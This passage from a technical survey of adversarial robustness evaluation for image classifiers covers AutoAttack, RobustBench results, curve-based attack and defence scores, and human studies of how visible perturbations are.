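(z_y − zₜ) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)),

where z₍₁₎ is the highest logit, z₍₃₎ the third highest and so on. This is the targeted DLR loss with its sign reversed, so it pushes the image away from class t. The attack goes over to ordinary DLR once the choice of t has largely stopped changing between steps. Al-Najjar and Jelasity detect that point on one batch of images and reuse the same step number for the rest.

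Raising z_y − zₜ alone would favour the true class, but the denominator can reverse that effect. Suppose the logits are 5 for the true class, 4 for its closest rival, 3 for each of the next two classes and −1 for class t. The gradient of the loss is then −1 for the true class, 0 for the closest rival, +0.75 for each of the next two and −0.5 for class t. The early steps therefore lower the true class's logit and steer the image towards the third- and fourth-ranked classes instead of the closest rival. This would help when the attack cannot reach the closest rival, much as using separate targets does.

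They tested six WideResNets, a common family of image classifiers, at 8/255 with 100 steps and one run. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet:

| Dataset and network | Auto-PGD, DLR | Variant A | Variant A+ | Targeted Auto-PGD | Seconds, A+ | Seconds, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 67.29% | 275 | 1,938 |
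| CIFAR-10, larger | 71.61% | 71.01% | 70.74% | 70.73% | 1,372 | 9,897 |
| CIFAR-100, smaller | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 38.81% | 215 | 1,241 |
| CIFAR-100, larger | 43.92% | 43.14% | 42.88% | 42.70% | 1,107 | 6,343 |
| SVHN | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 64.02% | 742 | 4,965 |
| TinyImageNet | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 31.28% | 648 | 3,294 |

On average, ordinary DLR falls 1.2 points short of targeted Auto-PGD, Variant A falls 0.4 points short, and Variant A+ falls 0.2 points short. Variant A+ takes between a seventh and a fifth of the targeted attack's time and about as long as ordinary DLR, so its gain over DLR does not come from extra runs. The largest remaining gap is 0.7 points, on SVHN. On three further L∞ models, where the untargeted attacks had five restarts, Variant A+ was within 0.16 points of the targeted attack but took nearly 60% as long.

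Al-Najjar and Jelasity also tried the reverse, a DLR gradient followed by cross-entropy. It was weaker than Variant A, and they conclude that cross-entropy is the better loss to start with. But that comparison also changes the main loss. The reversed version was stronger than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy throughout on all six models, by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Starting with the other loss therefore helped whichever loss was the main one, which suggests that the benefit comes more from a different starting point than from cross-entropy itself.

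Adding Variant A+ to targeted Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.08 points on the six models. Variant A+ therefore adds very little for an evaluator who can run the targeted attack, and is mainly useful as a faster replacement for it.

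## How perturbation size affects attack success

Most comparisons of losses and schedules so far have used a single budget, usually 8/255 or 4/255. Two models that both keep half their accuracy at 8/255 may differ widely at 4/255 or 12/255. An evaluator needs the attack's success rate at every budget to see such differences.

### From distances to a curve

An attack's success rate is the share of images on which it fools the model within a given budget. Cinà and colleagues define it as

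ASR(ε) = (number of images with d ≤ ε) / (number of images),

where d is the size of the smallest successful perturbation that the attack found for an image. Robust accuracy is 1 − ASR(ε), and the robustness–perturbation curve plots it against ε. An image that the model already gets wrong has a distance of zero, so the curve starts at the model's clean accuracy, its accuracy without any attack.

Suppose a minimum-norm attack finds distances of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 14 brightness levels for five images. These five numbers give the whole curve:

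| Budget | Success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 3/255 | 40% | 60% |
| 6/255 | 60% | 40% |
| 8/255 | 60% | 40% |
| 9/255 | 80% | 20% |
| 14/255 | 100% | 0% |

The curve is a staircase that drops by a fifth at each distance. The area under it is the average distance, here 6.4 levels, because each image adds a fifth to the height of the curve until the budget reaches its distance. (Papers that attack only correctly classified images report a different success rate. At 8/255 it would be 50% here, since the attack fools two of the four images that the model gets right.)

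A fixed-budget attack at 8/255 gives only one point on this curve, and each additional point requires another run. The attack shows that three images are misclassified and two are not, but its perturbations usually use the whole budget, so their size doesn't show whether a smaller one would have worked. To get distances from fixed-budget attacks, Cinà and colleagues start each image at 1/255. If the attack fails, they double the budget until it succeeds. If the first run succeeds, they halve the budget until the attack fails. They then use binary search. For the image at 9 levels, the attack fails at 1, 2, 4 and 8 and succeeds at 16. Five more runs, for a total of ten, narrow the distance to within a quarter of a level.

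Any attack should reach a 100% success rate when the perturbation has no size limit, so Cinà and colleagues treat a lower rate as a sign of a faulty attack. The Brendel–Bethge attack in the software library Foolbox reached only 42.9% on their CIFAR-10 models. The same attack nearly matched FMN in the comparison described earlier, so the fault is probably in the code or its settings.

### Ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers

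Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, maintain a public leaderboard of robust classifiers and a downloadable collection of most of them. In May 2026, the collection's L∞ results included these:

| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Most robust, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
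| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Most robust, Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The accuracy of ordinary models falls to zero well below these budgets. When any wrong label counted as success, Carlini and Wagner needed an average change of only two or three brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and about one on ImageNet.

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained keeps 44.04% accuracy under attack at 8/255, and the best figure has since risen by almost 30 points. Extra training data and larger networks account for part of the rise. One WideResNet-70-16 in the collection keeps 57.14% when trained without extra data and 65.87% when trained with it. Another training method gives 67.31% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 70.69% with the larger WideResNet-70-16.

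### AutoAttack

RobustBench tests its models with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that Croce and Hein built around Auto-PGD:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in one untargeted run of 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss, in nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. FAB, also in nine targeted runs of 100 steps.
4. Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries. It uses the model's output scores but no gradients.

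An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. The RobustBench instructions demonstrate reduced versions of the first two on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The model classified 46 correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy fooled it on 19 of those, and Auto-PGD with DLR fooled it on one of the remaining 27, which left 52% robust accuracy. A standard PGD attack had left 58%. The full AutoAttack on the whole test set gives 59.53% for this model, so 50 images are far too few to measure robust accuracy.

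Croce and Hein combined different kinds of attack because each can fail badly on some models. Across 49 models, the largest shortfall from the best single attack was 89 percentage points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB. Targeted Auto-PGD was the most reliable, with a largest shortfall of just under 12 points. FAB and targeted Auto-PGD both did worst on the same CIFAR-10 model. FAB left its clean accuracy of 79.28% unchanged, and targeted Auto-PGD reduced it to 32.34%. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 20.44%, which suggests that the model's gradients were misleading. The four attacks together reduced accuracy to 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% the model's designers had reported under attack.

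AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of the 49 models. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. On the remaining model, it came within 0.03 points of a PGD attack with 180 restarts. These results help explain why AutoAttack became the standard test. It also has no settings to adjust for each model, so different research groups can run the same test with moderate computation.

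Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. RobustBench applies it only to models that have generally non-zero gradients and make predictions without randomness or an optimisation loop. Models that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust. RobustBench also invites evaluations with attacks designed for a particular model, in order to record the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found.

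### Scoring an attack on the whole curve

AutoAttack measures robust accuracy at one perturbation budget, but not how close its attacks came to the smallest possible perturbations. AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, scores attacks over the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. It compares each attack's curve with the attack frontier, the curve given by the smallest perturbation that any of its attacks found for each image.

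Scionis and colleagues call the resulting score the Attack Optimality Index, or AOI:

AOI = (ρ₀ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ · ε₀ − A*).

Here ρ₀ is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the frontier. ρ₀ · ε₀ is the area of a box that encloses the frontier. The AOI is the area above the attack's curve within this box, divided by the area above the frontier within the box. It is 1 if the attack found the smallest known perturbation for every image, and 0 if it fooled the model on none of the correctly classified images within ε₀.

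Suppose a second attack finds distances of 0, 4, 5, 12 and 13 levels for the five images above. The frontier is then 0, 3, 5, 9 and 13, and the box has an area of 0.8 × 13 = 10.4. The areas under the curves are 6.2 for the first attack, 6.8 for the second and 6.0 for the frontier. The first attack scores (10.4 − 6.2)/(10.4 − 6.0), or 95.5%, and the second scores (10.4 − 6.8)/(10.4 − 6.0), or 81.8%. At 8/255 the two attacks look equally strong, because both leave 40% of the images correctly classified.

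A single hard image can push every attack's AOI towards 100%, because the box is as wide as the frontier's largest distance. If the fifth image took 40 levels under both attacks, the first attack's area would still exceed the frontier's by 0.2, but its score would rise to 99.0%. An AOI of 99% therefore doesn't mean that the perturbations are within 1% of the smallest possible.

In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues had already ranked attacks by the area between each attack's accuracy curve and a lower envelope of all the curves. They recombined the parts of known attacks into 576 attacks, 568 of them new, and found that the best attack depended heavily on the dataset, the norm and whether the model was robust. Cinà and colleagues accordingly average their score over several models. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses the same benchmark to choose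 attacks for robustness tests.

With a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes, targeted and untargeted Auto-PGD had the highest average L∞ scores on five CIFAR-10 models, at 97.6% and 97.5%. PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack, scored 90.8%. On four ImageNet models, targeted Auto-PGD scored 99.2% and PDPGD scored 98.2%. A fixed-budget attack combined with a search over budgets can therefore compete with attacks designed to find minimum-norm perturbations.

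Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack had a success rate of only 62.5% on CIFAR-10, about the same as single-step FGSM. The limit on passes puts this attack at a disadvantage because it normally runs gradient descent many times, so the result is better evidence about its efficiency than about what it could find with more passes.

Implementations of the same attack can differ as much as different attacks do. Auto-PGD scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10 in its original version but 77.5% in another library, which used five restarts by default and so tested fewer budgets with its passes. On ImageNet, the original version scored 39.1% and a third library's version scored 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used cross-entropy loss and the third library's version used DLR. The choice of loss can hardly explain the 58-point gap, since the two losses differed by less than half a point on average in the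 ImageNet comparison described earlier.

### Building an ensemble from the frontier

No single attack reached the frontier on every model, so in July 2026 Scionis and colleagues searched for the best combination of attacks within a fixed number of queries, counting each forward or backward pass as one query. Their study covers 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. They used 17 of the models to build the ensembles, then tested the ensembles on the 13 held-out models, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet.

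The L∞ pool consists of FMN, PDPGD and APGDmin, the version of Auto-PGD with a moving radius. APGDmin runs with either cross-entropy or DLR loss. Each attack has one standard run, five random restarts and nine targeted runs, with up to 500 steps per run. If APGDmin's two losses count as separate attacks, that makes 60 runs and up to 60,000 queries per image.

The ensemble starts empty. A greedy procedure then compares every way of giving a run more queries, in multiples of 100, and picks the one that raises the average AOI most per extra query. It repeats this until it has used all the allowed queries or no option improves the average AOI. Scionis and colleagues saved the ensemble at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries.

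AutoAttack doesn't return minimum distances, so they ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the results with straight lines to estimate its AOI. One of the ten was the reference budget, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. These are the L∞ results for the held-out models, where a higher AOI and a lower robust accuracy mean a stronger attack:

| Model | AOI, AutoAttack | AOI, 12,000-query ensemble | Accuracy at reference, AutoAttack | Accuracy at reference, ensemble |
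|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, C3 | 99.62% | 99.75% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| CIFAR-10, C4 | 99.46% | 99.69% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| CIFAR-10, C6 | 99.46% | 99.63% | 66.5% | 66.7% |
| CIFAR-10, C10 | 99.00% | 99.78% | 57.6% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10, C12 | 99.50% | 99.63% | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10, C16 | 99.52% | 99.87% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, C18 | 99.65% | 99.62% | 51.0% | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-10, C19 | 99.45% | 99.71% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
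| ImageNet, I3 | 98.31% | 99.12% | 53.9% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet, I6 | 99.55% | 99.37% | 32.2% | 33.1% |
| ImageNet, I8 | 99.56% | 99.50% | 39.1% | 39.6% |
| ImageNet, I9 | 98.29% | 99.24% | 53.8% | 54.0% |
| ImageNet, I10 | 98.62% | 99.46% | 53.0% | 53.1% |

The ensemble has a higher AOI on 10 of the 13 models, but the average lead is only about a third of a point. It averages 99.29% with 4,000 queries, and tripling the query limit raises that to 99.57%.

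At the reference budget, AutoAttack does slightly better than the ensemble. It leaves lower accuracy on eight models, including all five ImageNet models, while the ensemble leaves lower accuracy only on C10. The two attacks tie on the other four models, including C16, which was trained to resist a different norm and which both reduce to zero accuracy. Most of the differences are small, and 0.1 points corresponds to a single image. Scionis and colleagues point out that they optimised the ensemble for the whole curve rather than for the reference budget, which is a fair explanation.

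Estimating AutoAttack's curve with straight lines between only ten budgets may also have lowered its AOI. Where the curve flattens as it falls, these lines run above it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. Elsewhere they could make it look stronger. The error could be as large as some of the leads in the table. The ensemble has another advantage, because the frontier consists entirely of results from its own pool.

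AutoAttack used between 192 and 6,691 queries per image on these models at the reference budget, with the highest counts on the most robust models. For a single budget, it therefore needs fewer queries than the 12,000-query ensemble, and it is also slightly stronger. To plot a curve with ten budgets, however, AutoAttack has to run ten times, while one run of the ensemble covers every budget.

### What the ensemble chose

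The procedure could have spent most of its queries on one attack, but it divided them as follows under L∞:

| Attack and loss | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGDmin, DLR | 2,400 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| APGDmin, cross-entropy | 800 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 3,500 |
| FMN | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Even the smallest ensemble uses two algorithms, one of them with two losses. DLR gets the most queries, but at some point adding 100 queries to cross-entropy or FMN improved the score more than adding them to DLR. An evaluator who used only one attack or one loss would miss some of the smaller perturbations that the others find. The ensembles' AOI differed by less than 0.4 points between the 17 models used to build them and the 13 held-out models, so the ensembles don't seem to be specific to the models they were built on.

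Random restarts take 8,700 of the 12,000 queries, and targeted runs take only 100. In AutoAttack, by contrast, 18 of the 19 gradient-based runs are targeted. The difference is surprising, because targeted Auto-PGD beat the untargeted version in nearly all of Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. One possible reason is that no run towards a wrong class could have more queries than the run towards the class ranked just above it, while no such rule applied to restarts. The lack of targeted runs may also help explain why AutoAttack still leads at the reference budget.

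All three algorithms in the pool follow gradients, so the frontier can be far too high for a model whose gradients are misleading. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding attacks that don't need gradients. AutoAttack already includes one, Square Attack.

### Whether one budget gives the wrong ranking

Scionis and colleagues argue that a leaderboard should not depend on a single ε, because the order of two models can change with ε. When they ranked the ten ImageNet models with AutoAttack at ten L∞ budgets, every model's rank varied by at least two places.

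Much of this movement could come from budgets below the reference. At a budget of zero, models rank by clean accuracy, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench collection beats the most robust one by about a point. At 8/255 it is almost 74 points behind, so their accuracy curves cross in between. RobustBench lists clean accuracy next to robust accuracy, so readers can already see the order change. Some models are also so nearly tied that even a tiny change can swap them, such as I3 and I9, which differ by one image at 4/255.

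Crossings beyond the reference budget are a more serious problem for a leaderboard with a single ε, because neither of its two columns shows them. The paper reports observing only one pair that crosses there under L∞ (I1 and I3), but its other results suggest there are more.

These results come from a second score, the Defense Optimality Index, or DOI, which ranks models instead of attacks. For each image, Scionis and colleagues take the largest distance that any model achieved against the ensemble, and the curve through these distances is the defence frontier. A model's DOI is the area under its own curve divided by the area under this frontier. Several models rank differently by DOI than by accuracy at the reference budget:

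| Model | AutoAttack accuracy at reference | DOI |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, C4 | 67.8% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10, C19 | 67.8% | 83.7% |
| CIFAR-10, C6 | 66.5% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet, I3 | 53.9% | 75.0% |
| ImageNet, I9 | 53.8% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet, I10 | 53.0% | 82.0% |
| ImageNet, I4 | 51.3% | 79.5% |

C6 is 1.3 points behind C4 at 8/255, but the area under its curve is larger, so its curve must be higher at some other budget. C6 is also behind without any perturbation, since the matching models in RobustBench have clean accuracies of 88.74% for C6 and 92.16% for C4. The two curves therefore almost certainly cross above 8/255. The same reasoning applies to I3, which leads I4 and I10 at 4/255 and probably starts ahead of both, but has a smaller area under its curve.

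So the evidence against evaluating L∞ robustness at a single ε is stronger than the one published crossing suggests, but it mostly concerns which model ranks first. C6 replaces C4 and C19 at the top for CIFAR-10, and I9 replaces I3 for ImageNet. The order hardly changes lower down. No CIFAR-10 model moves by more than two places between the two rankings, and on ImageNet only I3 moves by more than one.

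The DOI doesn't depend on a single budget, but it gives equal weight to every budget up to the point where the defence frontier reaches zero. That range may include perturbations much larger than anyone evaluating the model cares about. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area doesn't show whether a model is stronger against small or large perturbations, and recommend looking at the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

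A full curve can also save queries when an evaluator compares a new model with an established one. After 4,000 queries, the curve for C9, a CIFAR-10 model, was already below C6's 12,000-query curve at every budget. More queries can only lower C9's curve, so Scionis and colleagues would reject C9 at that point. However, a stronger attack could lower C6's curve too.

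## How perturbation size affects visibility

An L∞ budget limits how much each pixel value can change, but small changes to thousands of pixels can still add up to visible noise. How visible the noise is depends on the image. Researchers who test models at 4/255 or 8/255 usually assume that people won't notice the change, or at least won't see a different object, but the budget doesn't guarantee either.

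### What a budget allows

A colour image of 224 by 224 points, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 pixel values. If every value moves by the full budget, the L2 norm of the perturbation is ε√150,528, or about 388ε:

| Budget | On a 0-to-1 scale | Brightness levels | Share of the full range | Largest L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.4% | 1.5 |
| 4/255 | 0.016 | 4 | 1.6% | 6.1 |
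| 8/255 | 0.031 | 8 | 3.1% | 12.2 |
| 16/255 | 0.063 | 16 | 6.3% | 24.3 |

Changing a single value by 8 levels gives the same L∞ norm as changing all 150,528 values by 8 levels, but an L2 norm 388 times smaller.

The budget also doesn't restrict where the changes go. Two neighbouring pixels can move in opposite directions, so at 8/255 they can end up 16 levels apart even if they started identical. That difference looks like grain in a clear sky but is hard to see in gravel, where neighbouring pixels may already differ by more. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) note in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* that attacks leave recognisable patterns particularly in very homogeneous regions.

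### PSNR and SSIM

Two other measures often appear beside the L∞ norm. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared change in brightness levels. Its unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher value means a smaller change. If every pixel value moves by 8 levels, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is 30.1 dB, the lowest possible at a budget of 8/255. The corresponding minimum is 36.1 dB at 4/255 and 48.1 dB at 1/255. PSNR takes no account of where the changes are.

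The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares the original (o) and the altered image (a) in small windows:

SSIM = (2μₒμₐ + C₁)(2σₒₐ + C₂) / ((μₒ² + μₐ² + C₁)(σₒ² + σₐ² + C₂)).

Here μ is the mean brightness of a window, σ² its variance and σₒₐ the covariance between the two versions. The small constants C₁ and C₂ keep the ratio stable when the other terms are near zero, and C₂ is usually (0.03 × 255)², or 58.5. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

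Suppose an attack moves every pixel up or down by 8 levels at random, leaving the mean brightness unchanged. In a patch of flat sky, the original variance is zero, so the SSIM is 58.5 / (64 + 58.5), or 0.48. In a patch of gravel with a standard deviation of 40 levels, the SSIM is 0.98. The L∞ norm and the PSNR are the same in both patches.

### Changes too small to save

Saving an altered image rounds every pixel value to a whole level. If a pixel started at 120, an altered value of 120.4 goes back to 120, while 120.6 becomes 121. Any change below half a level therefore vanishes, and the smallest nonzero L∞ norm of a saved perturbation is 1/255.

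Rounding pixel values to whole levels can undo an attack that has only just crossed the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner repaired such images with a greedy search that changed one pixel value at a time from one whole level to another. They report that this search never failed for their attacks.

They also claimed that on ImageNet they could make the classifier assign any label to an image by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Flipping the lowest bit turns 120 into 121 and 121 into 120, so the L∞ norm is exactly one level, or 0.0039. But the mean perturbations in their comparison were about 1.5 levels for a random target class and 2.6 for the least likely class. Some images and targets may have needed only one level, but the averages are too high for the claim to hold in general.

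A weaker version of the claim fits their results better, since the mean perturbation was about one level when any wrong label counted as success. A one-level change still isn't quite the same as flipping the lowest bit, because it also allows 121 to become 122, which changes the two lowest bits.

### Whether people notice

Researchers have often judged by eye whether their own attacks were visible. Carlini and Wagner, for example, judged that none of their altered CIFAR-10 images were visually distinguishable from the originals. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested such claims in *Hide and Seek* by surveying computer science students at three institutions. They used 20 attacks and six datasets, with a budget of 8/255 for the attacks that needed one. They collected 1,526 responses to questionnaires, each containing about 20 images or image pairs.

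Some of the students saw each altered image beside its original and judged whether the two looked identical. Others first saw three clean images from the same dataset, then judged single images as benign or suspicious. The rest judged single images without any reference.

When students saw the original image alongside, they noticed 62.0% of noise-like attacks, a group that includes FGSM and PGD, and called 5.2% of identical pairs different. When they saw only the three reference images, they flagged 49.4% of the noise-like attacks and 12.5% of the clean images. Without any reference, they flagged 23.7% of the clean images, so a high detection rate in that condition partly reflects a greater willingness to flag any image.

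The noise-like group includes Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which students noticed in only 23.3% of side-by-side pairs. Without it, the group's average detection rate would be about 67%. Someone who has the original and is looking for differences can therefore often notice a perturbation with a budget of 8/255.

Noise was harder to spot in complex ImageNet photographs than in synthetic digits on clean backgrounds. Liu and colleagues enlarged the small images fourfold for display, which probably made the noise in them easier to see.

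Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, found that people almost always missed the smallest perturbations but detected stronger ones (4/255 to 8/255) with some consistency. They conclude that robustness at low budgets deserves more weight because a human check would miss those attacks.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports lower detection rates for attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Participants who sorted 25 altered and 25 clean images identified 42% of the altered ones at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. In a second test, ten participants had to pick the 20 most perturbed images out of 40, all altered at 16/255. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from each of two others. Because participants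 had to pick half the images, the average was fixed at 50% and these figures only rank the attacks, but they still show how much visibility can vary at a single budget.

People may also accept an image as natural when they have no reason to inspect it closely. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 online participants saw altered images one at a time and called those made by PGD at 16/255 "natural and realistic" 77.3% of the time. The test included no clean images, so participants may have rejected some of the others because the original photographs looked odd.

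In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts looked at printed adversarial examples and chose 16/255 by majority vote as an imperceptible L∞ budget. This suggests that a perturbation can be harder to see on paper than on a screen, though six people's judgement of one kind of document is weak evidence about photographs on a screen.

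### Whether people see a different object

A visible perturbation may still leave the object easy to recognise. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked whether a small norm guarantees that people can still recognise the object. They showed separate groups of people different versions of the same images and asked each person to choose one of ten labels for each image. If the groups disagree about what an image contains, its versions cannot be perceptually similar.

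Their L∞ test used 100 CIFAR-10 images, 99 participants and a perturbation of 0.1, or about 25 levels. They made two altered versions of each image with PGD. After each step, they adjusted one version to raise its SSIM with the original and the other to lower it:

| Version | Participants | Accuracy | Mean confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36 | 91% | 4.45 |
| Altered, SSIM raised | 31 | 79% | 3.98 |
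| Altered, SSIM lowered | 32 | 36% | 3.04 |

The two altered versions had the same L∞ limit, but people's accuracy on them differed by 43 percentage points. That limit was more than three times the usual 8/255, though, and Sharif and colleagues concede that fooling people may be impossible at lower limits.

Later work suggests that perturbations of 8/255 can sometimes change what people see in an image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks at that budget on a classifier that combines several image resolutions. The model classified one altered image of a house as a road, and most human observers also saw a road. An altered image of the sea looked like a mountain. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such images are.

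*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) gives a better idea of how often perturbations affect human judgment. The researchers asked people to label clean and attacked versions of the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions, and every participant's accuracy fell by at least 21%. The model's 73.71% accuracy under attack matches the top L∞ entry in RobustBench, so the perturbation budget was almost certainly 8/255.

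The paper extrapolates a human accuracy of 90.46% on the whole attacked test set by assuming that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the model got right. The figure implies that they correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 that the model got wrong. The assumption is generous, since participants in the study by Sharif and colleagues correctly labelled only 91% of clean CIFAR-10 images. But the 2,629 images are unusually hard. If the model is the RobustBench one, it misclassified about a quarter of them before any attack.

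If an attack at 8/255 makes an image of a house look like a road to people, a model that answers "road" agrees with them, but the benchmark counts this answer as an error. Perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this budget may therefore be the wrong goal.

### Small biases in what people choose

Perturbations can also influence people without changing what they see. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), participants looked at two altered versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked. They had to choose the one that looked more like, say, a cat, even when the photograph showed something else. The perturbation budgets ranged from 2 to 16 levels.

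In three such experiments with almost 400 participants each, people favoured the version that neural networks also rated as more cat-like. The bias was about 3 to 7 percentage points above chance and grew with the perturbation budget. In one experiment, the second version contained the same perturbation flipped from left to right. Flipping it preserved its size but broke its match with the picture, so the amount of noise alone does not explain the preference.

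An earlier experiment in the same paper used 32 levels and showed each image briefly. Participants made more errors on adversarial images than on images with the perturbation flipped upside down, but the larger perturbation may have hidden important details. Veerabadran and colleagues found a smaller difference even with unlimited viewing time.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answers. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that earlier behavioural studies, including the one that paper re-examined, mostly used obvious alterations or synthetic patterns. Both findings can therefore be right. A bias of a few points in a forced choice is still much weaker than the effect on a classifier, which may change its label completely.

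### Stopping just past the boundary

An attack that uses its full budget often changes an image more than it needs to. *PGD-Imp* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this excess with two changes to PGD. The steps start small and grow, and their sizes add up to exactly ε, so the perturbation can't exceed the budget. Once the perturbation is large enough to survive rounding, the attack checks the rounded image after every step and stops when the classifier mislabels it.

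With a budget of 8 levels and 100 steps, the largest possible change after t steps is 8t(t + 1)/10,100 levels. This passes half a level at step 25, when the checks begin. On ResNet-50, the attack stopped after 34 steps on average, when a pixel can have changed by at most 0.94 levels, which rounds to one. The budget of 8 therefore mainly sets the step size.

Ordinary PGD already does well at a smaller budget. In the same study, ten steps at 2/255 fooled ResNet-50 on every image and had a PSNR of 43.7 dB, about the same as SSAH, an attack designed to be imperceptible. Running 100 steps raised the PSNR to 44.0 dB. Adding only the growing steps gave 47.0 dB, only the early stop 47.8 dB, and both 53.3 dB.

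Li and colleagues found that growing step sizes work better than shrinking ones when an attack stops early, even though small final steps help an attack settle. At a budget of 8/255, linearly growing steps gave 52.9 dB, constant steps 52.3 dB and linearly shrinking steps 51.6 dB. Their plausible explanation is that growing steps are still small when the image reaches the boundary, so the last one overshoots less. However, the schedule matters far less than stopping early.

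### Guidance that fades

AdvAD reduces the perturbation in a different way, by weakening its push as the attack succeeds. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAD*, borrow the procedure from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. The attack needs no trained diffusion model:

1. Mix the original image with fixed random noise.
2. Remove the noise over 1,000 steps. Without interference, this returns the original image.
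3. At each step, estimate the final image and use the classifier's gradient to adjust the noise slightly, so that the true class becomes less likely.
4. Limit each adjustment so that the final image stays within the L∞ budget.

AdvAD's adjustments fade because of its loss function. The attack increases log(1 − p_y), where p_y is the true class's probability. The slope of this loss with respect to the true class's logit has size p_y, while the slope of cross-entropy has size 1 − p_y. When p_y is 0.99, the slope's size is therefore 0.99 for AdvAD's loss and 0.01 for cross-entropy. When p_y has fallen to 0.01, these values are reversed. AdvAD doesn't replace the gradient with its signs, so a smaller slope produces a smaller change.

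These are results for untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs:

| Network | Attack | Success | Mean L∞ norm | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | PGD at 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.031 | 33.5 dB | 0.883 |
| ResNet-50 | AdvAD | 99.7% | 0.010 | 51.8 dB | 0.998 |
| ResNet-50 | PGD-Imp | 100.0% | 0.004 | 52.9 dB | 0.999 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | PGD at 8/255 | 99.9% | 0.031 | 33.7 dB | 0.885 |
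| ConvNeXt-Base | AdvAD | 100.0% | 0.016 | 48.6 dB | 0.996 |
| Swin-Base | PGD at 8/255 | 98.5% | 0.031 | 33.9 dB | 0.886 |
| Swin-Base | AdvAD | 100.0% | 0.013 | 50.6 dB | 0.998 |
| VisionMamba-Small | PGD at 8/255 | 95.7% | 0.031 | 33.7 dB | 0.888 |
| VisionMamba-Small | AdvAD | 99.7% | 0.016 | 47.9 dB | 0.996 |

On ResNet-50, the only network in the table with results for both new attacks, PGD-Imp did slightly better than AdvAD on every measure and took 57 seconds rather than 2,201. The diffusion procedure therefore seems unnecessary for making a small perturbation on that network. For targeted attacks towards the least likely class, PGD-Imp's mean L∞ norm was 0.01 and its SSIM was 0.996. Carlini and Wagner got the same L∞ norm for such targets on a different network.

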